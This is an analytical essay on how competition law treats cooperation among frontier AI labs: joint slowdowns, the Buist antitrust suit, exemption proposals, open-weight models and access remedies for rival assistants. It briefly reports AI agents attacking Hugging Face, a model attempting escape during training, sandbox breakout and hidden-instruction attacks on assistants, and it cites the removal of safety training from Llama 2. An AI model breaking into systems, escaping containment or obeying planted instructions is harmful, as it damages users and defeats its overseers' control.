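The EU and the UK have already issued guidance on how rivals may cooperate for a public benefit. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines include a safe harbour for sustainability standards that meet six conditions. Any competitor must be able to help write the standard, and outsiders must be free to ignore it. Participants must be free to exceed it, and may exchange only the sensitive information they need. Everyone must have fair access to the standard. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%.

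A common AI safety test could meet nearly all of these conditions. The largest labs' combined market share would exceed 20%, but they could still qualify if the test added little to the price of a model. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so some safety standards may already be covered. A short statement from the Commission would settle whether they are.

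The CMA's green guidance lets firms seek informal advice on a planned environmental agreement. The CMA does not expect to fine firms over an agreement if they disclosed everything relevant and resolved any concerns it raised. The CMA welcomed the AI industry's safety work in 2023, and it could support that work in practice by offering the same arrangement to labs that want to share incident reports.

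## Should rival labs be allowed to slow development together?

A joint slowdown is the hardest kind of safety cooperation to defend under competition law, because labs agree to give up some of their freedom to build and sell, and the law protects output and innovation more than almost anything else. Sharing a threat report leaves that freedom intact. Supporters reply that a joint slowdown may also be the most valuable kind of cooperation, because no lab can safely slow down alone.

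### Why labs don't slow down alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as controlling when AI above a given capability level gets developed in a country.

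Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, and each gives the outcome an illustrative score from 0 to 10.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A scores 8, B scores 8 | A scores 2, B scores 10 |
| **Lab A races** | A scores 10, B scores 2 | A scores 5, B scores 5 |

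Lab A scores higher by racing, whatever lab B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score 5, although each could have scored 8 if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down wouldn't help unless somebody could punish a lab for breaking it.

Labs that truly fear an accident may have an easier problem. If racing alone scored only 7, because the racer might cause a disaster that ruined it too, A would rather slow down if it knew B was doing the same. A would need reliable information about B, but no penalties for cheating. This matters in law because an outside inspector can supply the information without any contract between the labs, while penalties look like the terms of a cartel.

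According to Felstead, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Appeals without verification have failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

### What Amodei proposed

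Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September 2026. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) places that date in a week of alarming AI news. Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. He argues that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

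His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei accepts that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
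3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Competition law probably allows labs to agree on a common safety standard if it is open and voluntary. It treats an agreement to limit how fast they improve their products very differently, because such a limit directly restricts innovation.

Amodei wants labs to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not propose to halt training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers would have plenty to study in today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

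Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year. If labs together slowed the doubling time to eight months, the same growth would take two years, giving safety researchers an extra year. Customers would still see task length nearly triple in the first 12 months.

A joint slowdown would also delay useful abilities. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown could cause other families to lose someone in the same way, so its supporters need to show that it would prevent a greater harm.

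In the essay, Amodei argues that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible answer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab that slows down alone risks losing customers to a faster rival. But it also raises an antitrust concern, because the rivals would be agreeing to compete less and customers would lose the option of switching to a faster lab.

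### OpenAI's answer and the government's

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, both responded favourably. They did not all agree about the law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, added that the company's work with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver.

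Both companies could be right if they mean different things. Labs can exchange reports of attacks under existing law, but agreeing to limit the pace of development would be a large risk. Lehane spoke of coordinating on "safety matters", which could cover either.

FTC chairman Ferguson gave the first public hint of the administration's view on 15 September at Georgetown University, when he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson also pointed out that President Trump sets federal AI policy. The remark is good evidence of Ferguson's view, but it does not commit the FTC to anything.

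A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, used a harsher phrase and attributed it to the administration as a whole. Who said it, and where, remains unconfirmed. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption from both Congress and federal regulators, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. Either some companies wanted more in private, or someone described the request loosely. The difference matters because many people who could accept a narrow exemption would reject a broad one.

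The word "moat" fits some safety proposals better than others. A costly licence keeps newcomers out, but a limit on the pace of development that applies only at the frontier slows the leaders. Suppose the leading lab is 12 months ahead of a smaller one and works at half speed for a year. It makes six months' progress while the smaller lab makes twelve, so the gap shrinks to six months. The limit would give the leaders a moat only if it also applied to smaller labs before they caught up, or if it came with expensive approvals. Ferguson was objecting to a limit combined with such approvals, and his suspicion is reasonable if the labs want both.

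A slowdown could hurt customers even if it gave the labs no lasting protection from competitors. Labs that no longer fear a rival's next model have less reason to cut prices, and a smaller competitor may take many months to put the same pressure on them.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after the essay appeared. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* as a class action on behalf of other customers in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs use AI in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction to stop the alleged conduct.

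The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work as confirmation. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and argue they don't need any because the companies made the deal "in public".

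The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. They would gain little by disputing the motive, because the Supreme Court refused in the engineers' case to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts have long protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the lobbyists want a law that would hurt their competitors.

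#### Did the companies agree to anything?

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough alone. The four companies have all seen the same accidents, so each could have decided separately to be more careful.

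The public statements also lack details that a deal would normally have, such as how much the labs would slow down and for how long. Anthropic made its one firm commitment, to admit outside evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Lehane confirmed joint work on safety, but that might mean sharing information about attacks. The case against Musk's company looks weakest, because it relies on praise for an essay rather than a promise to follow it.

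But a court could still find an agreement if a chief executive publicly offered to slow down on condition that rivals did the same, and the rivals publicly accepted and acted on it. If the plaintiffs survive the first motion to dismiss, they can demand the companies' internal messages. These would probably show whether Lehane's talks were about threats or release dates, so the ruling on that motion may be the most important one in the case.

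Stan explains that the plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as proof that they meant to go ahead. This inference is weak, because a company that asks permission for future conduct has not necessarily begun it. If courts accepted the inference, labs would have a strong reason never to raise legal doubts in public, and officials would learn of joint plans later.

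#### What did subscribers lose?

Private plaintiffs who want damages must show that the agreement injured them, even when the agreement is illegal per se. The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions.

Suppose an agreement delays a better model by three months, and the improvement would have been worth $4 a month to each subscriber. Each subscriber loses $12, which the court would triple to $36, so damages for 5 million subscribers would total $180 million. These inputs are very hard to prove, because the plaintiffs have to establish when the model would have appeared without the agreement and how much more customers would have valued it. The companies will reply that labs often miss their own deadlines, and that a model released before it was safe would have been worth less.

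An injunction would avoid some of these problems because the plaintiffs would only have to show a threat of injury. It could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace, but it couldn't make any of them go faster, since each could still slow down on its own.

Stan described the case when it was two days old. It is unconfirmed whether the companies have since asked the court to dismiss it or whether a judge has ruled on anything.

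### Threat information and pace in Congress

Members of Congress have concentrated on the easier problem of information sharing. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, as Mills reports. The bill does not address how fast the labs develop their models.

Sharing safety information can help rival labs compete, but an agreement to slow development achieves its aim only by making them compete less. Suppose one lab learns that criminals are using a particular trick to make its model write malware, and it warns a competitor. The competitor fixes its own model the next day, and its customers get a better product. If the two labs instead agree not to train a more powerful model before June, their customers get a worse product until then than they otherwise would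 have.

Some messages would contain both a safety warning and commercially sensitive information. A lab might report that its new model tried to escape during training, and add that it is stopping work for three months. The escape attempt is a warning about loss of control, which the bill is meant to cover. But from the news of the pause, rivals would learn that they can compete less hard. A careful exemption would protect only the warning.

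Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a targeted exemption on national security grounds. Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, partly because of distillation. This argument supports sharing information, but if anything it counts against a slowdown, because a smaller American lead leaves less time to spare.

Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the clause had been dropped by mid-September. Adding an exemption to the defence bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year, while a separate bill can wait indefinitely for a vote. It is unconfirmed whether the clause has returned or whether the Banks-Schiff bill has advanced since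 July.

### Guidance, an exemption or a law?

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The most common answer was guidance without an exemption from antitrust law. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they are more useful for the reasons they give than as a measure of expert opinion.

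One expert preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute, an advantage when the technology changes quickly. Another thought a standards body could handle safety within existing law. A third wanted regulation in advance because the major developers had shown that they would not put safety first on their own. At least one contributor was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if labs coordinated openly without one.

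Guidance, the panel's favourite answer, works much better for joint testing than for a slowdown. Officials can use it to explain how they read the law, but it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and *Buist* is a private case. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours collaboration between AI firms, told the agencies that the central question is whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. An agreement to improve models more slowly would fail that test because it would, almost by definition, suppress innovation.

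The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. If he is right, the labs need a waiver mainly for the part of Amodei's plan that limits speed.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". They also propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership, so they accept that rivals may need to talk. Such a structure can control who attends and what they discuss, but it doesn't settle whether the labs may then agree to slow development.

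Felstead would exempt pauses only under narrow conditions, and thinks the cleanest answer would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a set danger threshold. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a shared pause, the last of which is also a legal duty of this kind.

Amodei has moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that complying with such a law should not shield companies from liability for harm, and agrees. Given that view, legal protection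 is unlikely to be his lab's main aim.

| Proposal | Does it let labs agree on pace? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Banks-Schiff bill | No, it covers threat information | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Exemption in the defence bill | Unconfirmed, though Gold calls it narrow | Probably dropped by mid-September |
| Amodei's waiver | Probably, for some conversations | Ferguson opposes the idea, and no waiver existed when *Buist* began |
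| Amodei's federal law | It makes an agreement unnecessary | An outline, published in November |

A law limiting the pace of AI development would solve the antitrust problem, but it wouldn't fully satisfy Ferguson, who also objects to regulations that keep newcomers out. Applying the limit only to the most capable models could meet much of that objection.

### The White House Accord and authorities abroad

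Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that the Accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments concern how each company runs itself, so a company can keep them without discussing release dates with anyone. Whether the Accord mentions antitrust is unconfirmed.

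Even a favourable sentence about antitrust in the Accord would give labs limited protection. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out how companies could obtain it. Labs that jointly slowed development with a president's approval would face the same problem.

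A waiver from Congress would also not change foreign law. The four companies in *Buist* sell their models in Europe, Britain and India. Authorities there can act against an agreement that harms local customers, even if the companies made it elsewhere. In the EU, for example, the companies would still have to meet the conditions of Article 101(3).

None of these authorities is known to have taken a position on Amodei's proposal. Law360 reported that the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, which suggests little support for a coordinated slowdown. Labs that wanted to slow development worldwide would have to ask several authorities for permission, and one refusal could undo the plan.

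### What a supervised slowdown would have to show

American law contains one model for a supervised agreement between rivals. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that carry out an approved voluntary agreement for national defence have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials monitor the agreement, and it expires after five years unless they renew it. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress designed it mainly to increase supply, so it is poorly suited to a slowdown, but a new law could copy its safeguards.

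Labs that wanted this kind of protection would first have to identify a specific danger that officials could check, such as a type of model that can break out of a sealed test environment. A general claim that AI is moving too fast would justify almost any restriction. Anthropic's research institute has acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. If the labs made those decisions, they could start a slowdown whenever competition became uncomfortable.

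Five years would be far too long for AI. A six-month limit would force the labs to return with evidence, and the most useful evidence would be how they had spent the time. Officials could ask how much computing power and how many researchers each lab had moved to safety work, and whether the danger had shrunk. A lab that spent the six months building a larger data centre would have benefited from the truce without doing much for safety. Officials should also watch prices, because increases during a slowdown would suggest that the labs were exploiting their customers.

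Outside evaluators would need to confirm that every lab had actually slowed down, which would be difficult. If the length of tasks that models can complete normally doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold at half speed. Evaluators might miss that difference if they tested only released models, because a lab can keep its best model for internal use. They would also need to see training runs and records of computing use, and Amodei's plan for employee-like access could provide both.

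Access alone may not change how a lab behaves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the comparison fails because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. A lab that invites evaluators in can presumably also ask them to leave. Karpf also doubts that a company can restrain itself when so much money is at stake, and notes that Anthropic, though alarmed by the risks, did not delay its stock market listing. Penalties would have to come from the government, since labs that fined each other for developing too fast would be running a cartel.

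The hardest part of designing an agreement to slow down is dealing with labs that don't join. Competition officials normally want outsiders to be free to ignore their rivals' agreements, so that customers still have a choice. But a careless outsider could then overtake the labs that had slowed down, and Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that this "could leave everyone less safe". A law covering every developer of the most capable models would remove the problem within one country, without asking the leading labs to police their competitors. It would not bind labs in China, so the American government would still have to decide how much of its lead to give up for safety.

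## Which competition remedies could make frontier risks harder to control?

Most competition remedies try to increase competition between rivals, unlike a joint slowdown, which would reduce it. These remedies give newer companies some of the models, data, customers or computing power that the leading firms have. The effect on frontier risk depends mostly on what a remedy transfers. Sharing a model that can break into computers is riskier than sharing a list of web addresses, which almost no one could use to cause harm.

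Few of the feared conflicts have actually happened.

| Measure | Feared conflict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Support for open-weight models | Users remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | Researchers have removed safeguards, but a catastrophe is only predicted |
| Duties to share data or open devices | A careless rival gets private data or control of people's phones | Predicted, since the main duties had not taken effect by autumn 2026 |
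| Staged release | Chosen customers get a head start | Restrictions occurred in 2026, but the harm to competition is predicted |
| Limits on cloud partnerships | A lab loses computing power or protection against theft | Predicted |

### Open-weight models

Authorities favour open-weight models because a new firm can use them without paying for pre-training, and because a supplier can't take the parameters back or raise their price. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

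A start-up can tolerate the delay before downloadable models match closed ones, and that delay gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. Suppose a closed model gains the ability in January to find a new kind of software flaw. Its developer can monitor how customers use it and block those who use it to attack others. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability by July or August, so software companies have until then to repair the flaws.

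Once someone has downloaded a model, its built-in safeguards give little protection. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. In 2024 the CMA described "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of a model for each task and so need less computing power for their size. These designs help small firms, but they make it harder to detect misuse by monitoring who rents large numbers of chips.

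Open weights can also make risks easier to control, because outside researchers can study the model's internals, reproduce a failure and test a fix without the developer's permission. When the weights are closed, the developer can cut off access for a researcher who embarrasses it.

The American dispute over Chinese models is about a different kind of security. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk, The Record reported. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

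A ban of that kind could protect an agency from a model with a hidden fault, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model. It would also reduce contestability somewhat, because companies chose these models for being cheap and easy to customise. American replacements would restore that choice, but equally capable ones would carry the same risk of misuse.

A better rule for releases would compare each new model with models people can already download, and test it with its safeguards removed. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of cyberattack exercises with existing open models. They do no better with the new one because it refuses to help, but once testers remove the refusals, the figure rises to 30%. The developer should use the 30% result and hold back the parameters while defenders prepare. If the figure had stayed near 10%, releasing the model would have added competition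 at little extra risk. The rule's weakness is that a foreign lab may publish an equally capable model a few months later, so holding back would gain only those months.

### Sharing data: the Google search judgment

The most detailed duty to share data so far comes from the American case against Google. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally kept its monopolies in search and search text advertising. A year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data with competitors, which he expected to "narrow the scale gap", as Fortune (2025) reported. The order also benefits AI companies. Mehta reasoned in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that chatbots now threaten traditional search engines and that Google must not extend its dominance to chatbots.

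The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lets approved competitors buy, at marginal cost, a list of the pages in Google's web index, with each page's spam score and the dates when Google first saw and last visited it. They can also buy some of the user data behind two of Google's search models. Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models. A rival can therefore build a better search product but learns little about making a more dangerous model. The main risk is to privacy, since people ask search engines about their illnesses and debts.

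Mehta required the government plaintiffs, advised by a Technical Committee of five independent experts, to decide on privacy and security measures before Google releases any user data. To receive the data, a rival must meet security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to compete and pose no risk to national security. It may not resell the data or use it for unrelated purposes.

Rivals must also requalify every year. The plaintiffs called this red tape and wanted to audit a company only when they had grounds for suspicion. Mehta sided with Google because by then "the mischief has likely already occurred". His reasoning would apply even more strongly to access to a dangerous model. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily, though he was mainly considering whether they still intended to compete. Seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which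 gives the committee good reason to check the security of well-known applicants as closely as that of unknown ones.

None of this has been properly tested yet. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the sharing duties during Google's appeal, because access was still months away, according to MLex (2026). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access. Google argues that it could expose trade secrets and be unable to recover them if it won the appeal, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Shared data is like open weights in this respect, because competitors would keep what they had learned from it even if a court reversed the order. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December.

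### Opening devices: Android and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's measures on Android come closer to frontier risk, because they let rival AI agents act on people's phones. The European Commission adopted them on 16 July 2026, ending proceedings it had opened in January. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open free of charge, nearly all of them by 1 August 2027. A rival assistant will be able to respond to its own wake word, see what is on the screen, and carry out tasks such as ordering a meal. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft measures "a substantive and well-targeted intervention".

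*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Google warned of a security catastrophe if outside apps got deep access to Android features. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the danger is real because attackers could trick each additional assistant on a phone with hidden instructions.

The Commission accepted part of this argument. For the five most sensitive features, including control of other apps, Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards first. Google and independent certifiers decide within four weeks of an application, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Few competition remedies include a safety test for AI agents, but this one requires the assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

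Wolters Kluwer criticises the Commission for leaving so much to Google, which may now judge whether its competitors keep up with new AI vulnerabilities, something that is hard to measure. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had held that a gatekeeper can't refuse outsiders just because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify trust. The complaint about vague conditions is fair, though agents that act across a whole phone seem to need stricter checks than the connected devices in the Apple case. Published pass marks and outside testers would address much of the complaint, especially if Gemini had to pass the same tests.

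American and European officials have also given Google different powers to act against a rival. Tech Policy Press prefers the American approach, which puts the plaintiffs and the committee in charge, but that approach could be too slow in an emergency. If Google accuses a rival of breaking its search advertising licence and the plaintiffs take the matter to court, Google normally has to wait at least two weeks before acting. That delay is tolerable for misplaced adverts but not when an agent is emptying bank accounts. In Europe, Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of severe and immediate harm to users. The safest arrangement would let the platform suspend an assistant at once and have an outside body decide within a few days whether to continue the suspension.

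The Commission issued a second set of measures on the same day, covering search data. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), chatbots with search functions can receive anonymised data from January 2027. Google may first assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. It could easily keep rivals out by making that assessment dishonestly.

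### When is a safety refusal a pretext?

Suppose a lab trains a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The lab sells access to security companies and also makes its own security product. A rival lab with a competing product asks for access, and the first lab refuses, citing safety.

The refusal may be lawful whatever the motive, because companies can usually choose their customers. Mehta quotes the US Supreme Court's warning that no court should impose a duty to deal that it can't "adequately and reasonably supervise". But the motive matters if the lab is dominant or a law such as the Digital Markets Act requires access. Officials would then need the following kinds of evidence.

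| Evidence | Points to a safety reason | Points to a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the risk assessment | The lab wrote it before the rival applied | The lab wrote it after refusing |
| The lab's own staff | Its product team works under the same controls | Its product team has free use of the model |
| Customers that don't compete | They face the same security test | They get in with weaker security |
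| Test results | Outside experts can repeat them | The lab won't show them even to officials |
| Scope of the refusal | It covers only the dangerous abilities | It covers ordinary coding help as well |
| A way to qualify | Written conditions and a deadline for an answer | No condition that the rival could ever meet |
| Money | No payment changes the answer | The objection disappears for a higher price |

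How the lab treats its own staff is probably the most revealing item, because a lab that really fears the model will accept some inconvenience itself.

Raw acceptance rates can make the lab look biased against competitors when it is actually rejecting applicants for poor security. Suppose it accepts 36 of 40 applicants that don't compete with it (90%) but only 4 of 20 that do (20%). Suppose also that an independent audit found adequate security at 38 of the non-competitors and only 5 of the competitors. Among the companies that passed, the lab accepted 36 of 38 non-competitors and 4 of 5 competitors, and refusing one qualified competitor is very weak evidence of bias. Officials would still have to examine the audit, since the lab could have chosen a standard that its rivals happen to fail.

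A lab may be glad to exclude a competitor and still be right that sharing its model is dangerous, so proof of a bad motive shouldn't automatically lead to an order for full access. The rival could instead use the model on the lab's servers, with every request logged and an outside monitor who doesn't report to the lab's sales staff. It could then test its customers' systems without holding the model's parameters. The lab should have to prove the danger, because it has the test results, and the rival should have to prove that its own security is adequate.

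All this takes people who understand the technology. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting hands-on engineers on the Google committee, because managers alone couldn't judge the company's claims about what is technically possible. It also recommends that officials treat any dispute lasting more than 30 days as a likely problem. A similar limit would suit disputes over a lab's safety refusal. The refusal could stand for a month while experts checked the evidence. After that, the lab would need a decision in its favour to keep the refusal in place.

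### Staged releases

In a staged release, a lab gives a new model to a few customers before everyone else. The aim is to find faults and let defenders prepare while the lab can still withdraw the model. This safety measure also affects competition, because someone decides which customers get the model first.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the American restrictions amount to a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

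The framework gives the government itself early access. It is unconfirmed which companies got GPT-5.6 first, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the two labs differently because their models posed different dangers. Anthropic couldn't offer its best models for 19 days, long enough for some customers to try a competitor.

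Early access to a model can give a company a large advantage. If a model leads the market for about four months, a 30-day head start over competitors covers about a quarter of that time. Labs and officials will choose large firms with established security teams for early access, and a lab may also favor its investors. Small companies would then get each model late, and so might the volunteers who maintain free software that much of the internet relies on.

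Equal-access duties could clash with staged release. Under the Android measures, rivals must get any new function of the 11 features as soon as Google's own services do. Google therefore can't launch a risky new function for Gemini alone and watch the effects for three months before opening it to rivals. This could make Google more careful, since it has to be ready for every certified assistant at once, but a fault could also reach many assistants on the same day. A short exception for small trials would help, provided Google could not advertise or sell the function during the trial.

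For staged releases in general, the labs or the government could publish the security conditions for early access and admit any organisation that meets them, with some places reserved for small defenders. Early users could agree to use the model only to repair their own and their customers' systems until the general release. The Google judgment limits the use of shared data in a similar way. Setting an end date for the restricted period would keep early users' advantage from becoming permanent.

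### Merger control and cloud partnerships

The FTC's partnership study described how heavily leading labs depend on the cloud companies that fund them. An authority could use merger control to limit these ties, but the CMA ended all three of its reviews at the jurisdiction stage.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Why the CMA could not go further |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
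| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gained control |

Material influence means being able to affect a company's policy without controlling it. Because the CMA went no further than the question of material influence, it never decided whether the partnerships harm competition, and safety played no part in the outcome.

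In the Google search case, the US Justice Department first asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences in a changing industry. Kowalski and colleagues similarly argue that partnerships can help a small developer enter the market by securing its computing power, but can also leave it dependent on its partner.

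Separation could make computing power more expensive. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year with a partner that gives it a 20% discount, and uses 5% of the capacity for safety research. Without the discount, the same money buys a fifth less computing. The lab could still do as much safety research by raising that share from 5% to 6.25%. Separation would not force the lab to cut safety work, though a lab in a race might choose to. An authority could require the lab to maintain the work for a few years as a condition of the separation.

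Separating a lab from its cloud partner could either weaken or improve security. A lab that moved from one cloud company to three would have copies of its model in more places. If each company had a 1% chance of a theft in a year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 1% to almost 3%. But separation could also end the partner's engineers' access to the lab's technology. A sensible order would set a security standard for the new hosts and allow enough time to move the model safely.

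A lab's partner can influence its safety decisions for better or worse. In its 2023 safety policies, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that reviewed very capable models before release. Such a board gives a second company the chance to object, and fully separating the companies would end it. If officials worry that an investor will press a lab to launch, they could ban contract terms that penalise the lab for a documented safety delay. The partner could still raise safety concerns, and the lab would keep its supply of chips.

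### Remedies that can serve both aims

Some remedies increase competition without giving anyone new access to a dangerous capability. The best example is easier switching, which makes it easier for customers to leave a careless lab and for authorities to suspend it. When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, the customers who could switch presumably lost the least.

The Google judgment limits the company's distribution deals for search, Chrome and its AI products to one year, which encourages switching. Google also can't require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store. A manufacturer that discovers a serious fault in an assistant will therefore soon be free to promote another. In Britain, the CMA wants AI assistants to appear on the screens where people choose a search service. It is considering technical and security requirements for them (Koopman, 2026, *AI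 rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*). These requirements would serve both safety and competition if they screened out unsafe assistants without favouring well-known ones.

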